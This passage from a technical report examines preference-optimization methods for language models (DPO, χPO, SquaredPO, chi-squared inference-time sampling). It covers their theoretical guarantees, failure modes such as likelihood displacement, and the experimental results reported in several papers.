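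Choosing the best β also requires knowing C. If C is unknown, setting β proportional to 1/√n gives a bound that grows with C instead of √C.

#### An example with two rare responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. With n = 100 in their construction, the reference policy gives probability 0.5 to a safe response with reward 0.5, 0.49 to a poor response with reward 0, and 0.005 to each of two rare responses. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, but we don't know which. About 13% of datasets with 100 pairs contain neither rare response, so we can't learn from them which is better, and the fitted reward may be higher for the wrong one.

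With that wrong reward and β = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy gives the bad rare response 60% of the time and the safe one 40%, for a true expected reward of 0.20. The χPO policy relies less on the same wrong reward, giving the safe response 93% of the time and the bad one 3%, for a true expected reward of 0.47.

Using the same β for DPO and χPO favors χPO, because its penalty is stronger. With the best β for each, DPO reaches 0.42 (at β ≈ 0.22) and χPO reaches 0.48 (at β ≈ 0.07) in this example. DPO's shortfall would also shrink roughly as 1/√n as the data grow, so this example alone doesn't show that DPO fails for every β. Huang and colleagues rely on a more elaborate construction in their appendix for that claim.

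#### Preferences that no reward explains

They also consider annotators whose preferences don't come from any reward, and who may for instance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The natural target is then a policy that does best against its strongest opponent. They prove that even when the reference covers such a policy well, there are problems where every algorithm stays a fixed distance from it, however many preferences it is given. A repeated version of χPO, in which the policy plays against earlier versions of itself, has a guarantee under the stronger condition that, for every policy, the reference covers some response strategy that does nearly as well as possible against it.

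### Summarization experiments

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with preferred and rejected summaries. The reference model was a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained models with χPO and DPO, using the same settings, for one, two or four passes through the data (epochs), and repeated each run with three random seeds. GPT-4o then judged the trained models' summaries against a baseline. The table shows win rates with standard errors.

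| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At the usual DPO setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO perform about the same. DPO gets worse with longer training and collapses at β = 0.005. χPO degrades far less, although four epochs at β = 0.05 hurt it too.

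Part of this is again because χPO regularizes more strongly than DPO at equal β. Suppose the rejected response stays at its reference probability and the implied reward gap must reach 2, which corresponds to an 88% preference. With β = 0.05, χPO reaches that gap when the preferred response becomes 37 times as likely as under the reference policy. DPO requires a factor of exp(40), about 2 × 10¹⁷. Huang and colleagues found that the χPO models stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence. They tested no β above 0.05, so a more strongly regularized DPO might also have held up over four epochs.

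The two methods' best results are 56.5% and 55.8%, a difference well within the error. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates a β that is too small or too much training. Someone who can tune DPO carefully has less to gain from χPO, at least on this task and with a model this small.

### Keeping pure chi-squared and solving for λ when sampling

The KL term is needed only because a preference loss has to recover rewards from a policy. If we already have a reward model, we can derive the policy from the rewards instead, and it doesn't matter if the policy gives some responses zero probability. We can, for example, train the policy by reinforcement learning with a chi-squared penalty. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, skip training and sample from the optimal chi-squared policy each time a user sends a prompt.

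The two-stage method InferenceTimePessimism uses the form π_ref(y) max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β) for the policy, so its λ equals our λ minus β. Responses with rewards at or below its λ get zero probability.

First, it draws N responses from the reference model, scores them, and finds the λ for which max(0, (r − λ)/β) averages one over the sample. Sorting the scores makes this quick. We first assume that every response stays in, so λ is the average score minus β. If the lowest score is below this λ, we remove the responses with that score and recompute λ from the rest, repeating until every remaining score is above λ. With the exact probabilities of the three-response case, λ is first 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38. The first response's reward of 0 is below this, so we remove it. The new λ is (0.88 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.76, which is below both remaining rewards, so we stop. Adding β gives 1.26, as before.

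Second, the algorithm goes through responses from the reference model and accepts each with probability proportional to its density ratio. In the example, it always accepts the third response, accepts the second 68% of the time and never accepts the first. An acceptance takes about 2.5 draws on average, and the accepted responses follow the chi-squared optimum, (0, 0.504, 0.496). If the algorithm accepts nothing within the budget, it returns one more draw from the reference model.

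The method needs relatively few draws because the chi-squared density ratios are bounded. The number of draws grows like R/β, apart from a logarithmic factor, whereas sampling from the reverse KL optimum in this way can take about exp(R/β). We still can't sum over all the responses of a language model, but a modest sample is enough to estimate λ here because no rare response can have a huge weight. Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that a small error in λ does little harm.

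#### Comparison with best-of-N

The usual way to spend extra computation on a prompt is best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Increasing N raises the chance of drawing a better response, but also of drawing one that the reward model overrates. The bound on the shortfall has one term that shrinks like C/N and another that grows like √N × ε, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on reference responses. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3).

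The chi-squared sampler's shortfall has the same three-term bound as χPO's, with this ε. A good choice of β reduces this bound to order √(C ε²), and no algorithm that works from samples and scores can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The bound also holds for every sufficiently large N, so quality can still fall as N grows, but not below the level the bound guarantees.

The experiments used grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and competition mathematics (MATH), with four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference model, Phi-3-Mini. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples.

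| Task and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, chi-squared | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU, chi-squared | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH, chi-squared | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

Chi-squared did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the uncertainties are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other two tasks. The only clear difference is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N did worse than no selection. The comparison also favors chi-squared, because each chi-squared entry uses the best β while best-of-N uses a fixed N.

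Huang, Block and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because of the tasks. Each answer is either right or wrong, and for such rewards their theory predicts that best-of-N is already close to optimal when N is well chosen. They expect a larger advantage when quality varies by degrees, as the correctness of a whole proof can.

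## What minimizing the loss does and does not guarantee

If f is strictly convex and its slope at zero is −∞, the tangent-line argument shows that the policy minimizing the f-DPO loss is also the optimal one. This holds only for an ideal dataset and an ideal model, which must meet four conditions:

- Annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, using the reward we want to maximize.
- Each compared pair has enough labels to show how often annotators prefer each response.
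- For every prompt, the compared pairs link all the responses that the reference policy can produce.
- The model can represent the optimal policy.

Training also has to reach the minimum. If f is not convex, even that may not be enough, as the earlier example with three solutions showed.

### One label per pair

Most preference datasets contain a single label for each pair, so one response wins every time. No finite reward gap fits such a pair, so a model that could adjust each pair separately would keep widening the gap forever. In practice, similar pairs share the model's parameters and developers stop training early. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *C-3DPO* that early stopping in effect prevents the model from overfitting to these one-sided labels.

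One-sided labels also explain a recent claim about when DPO differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard pipeline that fits a reward model first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, state that the two methods optimize the same objective only if the optimal policy gives the preferred response in every pair more probability than the rejected one. Under reverse KL, this requires

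log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ) > −( r(y_w) − r(y_l) )/β

The condition fails when the reference policy strongly favors the worse response and β is large. In the three-response case, raising β to 4 gives the optimal policy (0.391, 0.350, 0.258). This policy makes the first response more likely than the third, although annotators prefer the third 88% of the time.

But DPO still finds this policy if the data contain enough labels. When 88% of the labels favor the third response and 12% favor the first, the average loss is smallest at an implied reward gap of 2. The third response's density ratio is then exp(2/4), or 1.65, times the first's, as in the optimal policy.

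The proof that the methods differ assumes that the preferred response always wins. Widening the gap then always lowers the loss, so the optimal policy can't minimize it. This step doesn't use the assumption that the condition on the reference policy fails, so it also applies at β = 0.5, where the condition holds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind the DPO loss is valid whichever response the optimal policy favors. The two methods therefore differ because the labels are one-sided, and the condition doesn't determine when they differ.

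Yang and colleagues warn that the loss can fall while the model still gives the rejected response more probability than the preferred one, because the loss measures how far the model has moved from the reference. This is true for every f, since β f′(u) depends only on the density ratio. They add a margin to the loss that pushes the preferred response ahead. This changes the objective, but it may be worth doing. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, from 28.9% for DPO to 32.6%, with an uncertainty of about 2 points on each figure.

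### Responses that nobody compared

A typical dataset compares two responses per prompt and says nothing about the rest. The loss then supplies one equation for two unknown density ratios:

β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) = the reward gap implied by the labels

Asadi and colleagues give an example with β = 1, reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and labels that favor the first response ten to one. DPO then requires the first response to be 20 times as likely as the second. Both (0.4, 0.02) and (0.001, 0.00005) satisfy this. (The paper misprints the last number as 0.0002.) Both responses become more likely in the first solution and less likely in the second.

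Changing the divergence changes the equation, but there is still only one equation. The table uses the three-response case again, with data on only the second and third responses, and adds forward KL. As before, β = 0.5. Every policy in a column has the same loss.

| Density ratio of the third response | Policy under reverse KL | Policy under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Its optimal value | (0.027, 0.392, 0.581) | (0.116, 0.267, 0.617) |
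| 1 | (0.665, 0.135, 0.200) | (0.633, 0.167, 0.200) |
| 0.1 | (0.967, 0.013, 0.020) | (0.952, 0.028, 0.020) |

In the last row, the response with the lowest reward gets more than 95% of the probability. More labels for the same pair would not fix this. So Yang and colleagues list a connected set of comparisons as a separate requirement for extending their result from pairs to whole policies.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the average DPO loss into two terms and trace the problem to the second, which doesn't need labels. The first term raises the log-probability of responses that win more than half their comparisons and lowers that of the others. The second pulls every predicted preference toward 50%, which keeps the policy near the reference. Ordinary DPO computes both terms on the compared pairs only, but the second could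 cover every possible response.

If it does, and a minimizer exists, all the unseen responses have the same density ratio. Guo and colleagues prove this for reverse KL. The same algebra works with β f′(u) in place of β log u whenever f″ is positive, so the result extends to the other strictly convex divergences in this report that have a usable loss. To avoid summing over all texts, Guo and colleagues treat the unseen responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labeled responses.

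In the three-response case, suppose we again compare only the second and third responses and give all three equal weight in the second term. Under reverse KL, with both terms at full strength, the minimizer is (0.485, 0.159, 0.356). The first response stays near its reference probability of 0.5, while its probability under the true optimum is 0.027. The second term thus gives unseen responses a reasonable default, but it provides no information about whether they are good.

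### Annotators who do not follow Bradley-Terry

Suppose annotators' choices depend on reward differences through the normal CDF instead of the logistic function. If three responses have rewards 0, 1.6 and 2, annotators would choose the second over the first 94.5% of the time, the third over the second 65.5%, and the third over the first 97.7%. Under Bradley-Terry, these percentages correspond to reward gaps of 2.85, 0.64 and 3.76. The first two gaps would have to add up to the third, but their sum is 3.49, so no set of rewards fits all three percentages. The f-DPO minimizer is then a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

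Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows how to avoid choosing a formula for annotators. His results cover general f-divergences, provided f is strictly convex and twice continuously differentiable, with a slope of −∞ at zero. Let Φ be the unknown function that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. Substituting the reward from the stationarity condition gives

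P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ( β [ f′(u₁) − f′(u₂) ] )

A comparison therefore gives information only about the difference in f′, whatever Φ is. Since Φ is unknown, the data can't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling β and stretching Φ to match would fit the data equally well. Kallus fixes the scale by limiting the average divergence from the reference policy instead of choosing β.

The data can still identify the policy if they compare at least three responses with a rich enough range of reward gaps. The gap between the first and third responses is the sum of the gap between the first and second and the gap between the second and third. A distortion of the reward scale would have to preserve this relation for all gaps, and only multiplication by a constant does. Kallus proves that three learning methods recover the optimal policy with enough data, assuming the model can represent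 it and the comparisons cover the responses the reference policy produces. His bound on the policy error also assumes that the reference policy gives every possible response at least some minimum probability, which is extremely small for long texts. The result is therefore more useful for understanding what can be learned from preference data than for estimating how much data a language model needs.

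*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) keeps the DPO loss but does not assume Bradley-Terry. It finds that the policy minimizing this loss favors responses that are more common among winners than among losers, and may differ from the RLHF policy.

### Models that cannot represent the optimum

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't represent every policy. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the derivations of DPO and f-DPO both assume it can. When the model can't represent the optimal policy, minimizing the loss may not be equivalent to optimizing the original objective.

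Each policy the model can represent implies a set of rewards, which determine the preferences it predicts. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO chooses the policy whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The proof uses only the form of the preference loss, so the result also holds for f-DPO, with implied rewards β f′(u).

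The policy that best fits the preferences can be worse than the reference policy. In an example adapted from earlier work, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy makes them equally likely. The model has a single parameter θ and can only produce probabilities proportional to (exp θ, exp(−θ), 1). Raising the probability of the first response therefore lowers the probability of the second, which has the highest reward.

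Suppose almost all the data compare the first and third responses, and let β = 10. DPO matches their reward gap of 1 by setting θ to 0.1, which gives the policy (0.367, 0.301, 0.332). Its expected reward is 1.97, below the reference policy's 2. Among the policies the model can represent, the one that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty has θ ≈ −0.053 and an expected reward of 2.02. The example has no labeling noise, so adding more labels in the same proportions can't correct the result. If the data instead compare all three pairs equally often, DPO sets θ to about −0.043 and comes close to the best policy.

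Choosing another smooth divergence doesn't help either. With a large β, the policy stays near the reference, where generators with the same f″(1) give nearly the same implied rewards, so f-DPO leads to the same error.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with RLHF when both have unlimited data. The result depends on which model is too limited:

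- If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the optimum, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better.
- If the policy model can represent the optimum but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as RLHF.
- If neither can, either method may do better.

Shi and colleagues prove these results for reverse KL, but the two "at least as well" statements extend to any strictly convex f that gives a valid loss. In the first case, RLHF has access to the true reward and chooses the best available policy by definition. In the second, f-DPO finds the optimum by the tangent-line argument. Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't always close the gap in the first case, even with a sampling method designed to make DPO follow the RLHF objective.

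They also find that DPO can need more data than training a reward model does when both models are large enough. In their example, the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model that uses this sparsity has an error of roughly (k log d)/n, while the DPO error is at least of order d/n. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, k log d is about 35 and d is 1,000. They prove this gap for reverse KL, and it may not hold for other divergences.

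### When both responses lose probability

DPO training often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, an effect called probability displacement or likelihood displacement. The loss still falls because the rejected response loses more probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that the lost probability moves to responses outside the dataset.

The lack of an equation for unseen responses explains why displacement is possible, but not why it happens so often. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several papers that attribute displacement to pairs with similar responses. When the responses share much of their wording or internal representation, an update that lowers the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. Displacement can be especially harmful in mathematics, where few responses are correct, so probability lost by a correct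 answer is likely to go to a wrong one.

A fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always a mistake, though. In the three-response case with β = 0.1, the reverse KL optimum lowers the second response's probability from 0.3 to 0.027 because the third response is better. If the dataset compared only the first two responses, the second would be preferred, and the correct policy would still make it much less likely. Displacement is harmful when the probability goes to worse responses, but we can't tell whether this has happened from the probabilities of the labeled pair alone.

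Most remedies add information that the loss lacks. Asadi and colleagues penalize changes in the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses, measured directly or through logarithms. If the model satisfies this constraint exactly, the preferred response's probability must rise and the rejected one's must fall. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push on rejected responses that have already become unlikely, and describes DPO-Positive, which prevents the preferred response's probability from decreasing. Pipano and colleagues propose changing f instead, which would avoid adding a term and having to choose its strength.

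### A second objective behind the same loss

Their argument starts from an objective that penalizes only the responses in the dataset. Let S be the set of responses that the data contain for a prompt. The objective is

maximize over π:  E_π[ r(y) ] − β Σ_{y in S} π_ref(y) f(u(y))

By Lemma 1 of the paper, if f is DPO-inducing, substituting any policy that is optimal for this objective into the Bradley-Terry model gives the ordinary f-DPO loss. The marginal penalty on responses in S is the same as before, so the earlier derivation of the loss still works for any pair of them.

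Unseen responses have no penalty, so any probability outside S goes to the unseen response with the highest reward, or to several if they tie. The policy can drop all the other unseen responses. Suppose the data compare only the first and second responses in the three-response case, again with β = 0.5. The table shows the optimal policies under reverse KL with f(u) = u log u.

| Responses that the penalty covers | Optimal policy | Reward gap between the first two responses, from the loss formula |
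|---|---|---|
| All three | (0.027, 0.392, 0.581) | 1.6 |
| First and second only | (0.003, 0.050, 0.947) | 1.6 |

Both policies fit the data perfectly. Here the second policy gives most of its probability to the best response, but if the reward model overrated a nonsensical response absent from the data, the policy would give most of its probability to that response instead. The f-DPO loss can't be used to tell whether an objective guards against this.

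Lemma 2 gives a limit on the responses in S. Suppose f has its only global minimum at c, where c is at most 1, and some unseen response has a reward at least as high as every response in S. Then every optimal policy for the restricted objective satisfies

π(y) ≤ c π_ref(y)  for every y in S

A policy that gives a response in S a density ratio above c isn't optimal. Lowering that ratio to c and moving the spare probability to the best unseen response reduces the penalty, because f is smallest at c and the unseen response has no penalty. This change doesn't lower the expected reward.

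DPO's generator, u log u, has its minimum at 1/e, so every response in the dataset must fall to 37% of its reference probability or lower. The minimum is at 0.567 for the χPO generator and at 1 for the SquaredPO generator, ½(log u)². Pipano and colleagues conclude that DPO is the most prone to displacement of the three and SquaredPO the least. They call f displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above, and say this is necessary to prevent displacement.

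### The criterion depends on how we write f

Adding a(u − 1) to f moves the minimum of f but, as before, changes neither the divergence nor the loss. Pipano and colleagues do not address this problem with the criterion.

| Generator | Loss | Minimum at u = |
|---|---|---|
| u log u | DPO | 0.37 |
| u log u − u + 1 | DPO | 1 |
| u log u − 2(u − 1) | DPO | 2.72 |
| ½(log u)² | SquaredPO | 1 |
| ½(log u)² + u − 1 | SquaredPO | 0.57 |

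The first three generators define the same divergence, loss and training run, but the first fails the criterion and the other two pass. The two SquaredPO generators are also equivalent to each other. For any strictly convex f with a derivative at u = 1, the equivalent generator f(u) − f′(1)(u − 1) has its minimum at 1, so the criterion can't rule out any divergence defined by such an f. The ranking of DPO, χPO and SquaredPO comes from how their generators are usually written.

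Both lemmas are still correct. The extra term a(u − 1) averages to zero over all responses but not over S alone. In the restricted objective, it acts as a penalty of βa per unit of probability the policy gives to S. In the previous example, replacing u log u with u log u − u + 1 removes a penalty of β per unit and changes the restricted optimum from (0.003, 0.050, 0.947) to (0.009, 0.135, 0.856). With the full divergence penalty, both generators give (0.027, 0.392, 0.581).

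Lemma 1's result that the loss doesn't control unseen responses is the only part of the argument that survives, and it applies to SquaredPO too. If we add a(u − 1) to the SquaredPO generator with a large enough a, its minimizer moves as close to zero as we like. By Lemma 2, the same SquaredPO loss then comes from a restricted objective whose optimal policies almost eliminate the responses in the dataset. No choice of f removes this possibility, because the data provide only differences between implied rewards.

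The shape of f′ could still make displacement less likely during training, since adding a constant doesn't change that shape. Under SquaredPO, the implied reward changes by β(1 − log u)/u per unit of log u. With β = 0.01 and a preferred response whose log u has fallen to −5, this is 8.9, while for DPO it is always 0.01. If the model still ranks the pair wrongly, SquaredPO therefore raises the preferred response's probability with a much larger gradient than DPO does. This supports describing SquaredPO as DPO with an adaptive penalty coefficient. A non-convex generator may not be necessary for this effect, since forward KL's implied reward changes by β/u, which also grows as u falls.

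The adaptive coefficient has a drawback when a response's probability rises well above its reference value. Once u exceeds e, f′ starts to fall, and the SquaredPO gradient pushes a preferred response down and a rejected one up. The effect is weak, and rejected responses may seldom rise that far, but it reverses the direction of training, which an adaptive penalty alone would not do.

### SquaredPO experiments

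Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit summaries that Huang and colleagues used for χPO. They trained for four epochs with β = 0.01 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They used GPT-4 to compare summaries from each trained model with those from the reference model on 512 validation posts. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the reference.

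| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7% | 51.2 ± 0.8% | 51.8 ± 1.0% |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1% | 48.9 ± 1.1% | 45.0 ± 1.1% |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7% | 48.3 ± 1.1% | 34.7 ± 1.3% |

DPO became much worse than the reference with longer training, while SquaredPO didn't. But SquaredPO barely improved on the reference, and DPO after one epoch had the highest win rate in the table. These results are good evidence that SquaredPO is robust to overtraining, but little evidence that it learns to write better summaries.

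After one epoch, SquaredPO, χPO and DPO scored almost the same on general chat benchmarks. Their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 29.2%, 29.3% and 29.6%, and their MT-Bench scores were 7.92, 7.90 and 7.93 out of 10.

SquaredPO and DPO differed more in displacement. The probability of preferred responses fell under both, but it fell less under SquaredPO, which also avoided the most extreme falls. Pipano and colleagues also tracked each preferred response whose probability fell in the first epoch. The table shows how many of these probabilities kept falling in every later epoch, both in this test and in a second one with a much smaller model.

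| Model and dataset | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR | 99.63% | 4.21% |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback | 35.57% | 1.64% |

These percentages measure how persistently the probabilities fell, not by how much. They fit the explanation based on the adaptive coefficient, but they don't show whether SquaredPO kept the lost probability from moving to bad unseen responses.

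Part of the difference may come from how little SquaredPO has to change the model. As calculated earlier, at β = 0.01 it can fit an 88% preference with a far smaller change in log u than DPO needs, so at the same β, DPO's loss favors further change much more strongly. A DPO run with a larger β, or one that stopped after the first epoch, would be a fairer comparison for someone choosing between the methods.

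Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings for SquaredPO, which might do better with settings tuned for it. They compared win rates on only one model and one dataset, and did not test full fine-tuning. They also had to cap the factor 1/u at exp(50) to prevent overflow, so SquaredPO shares a numerical weakness with forward KL.
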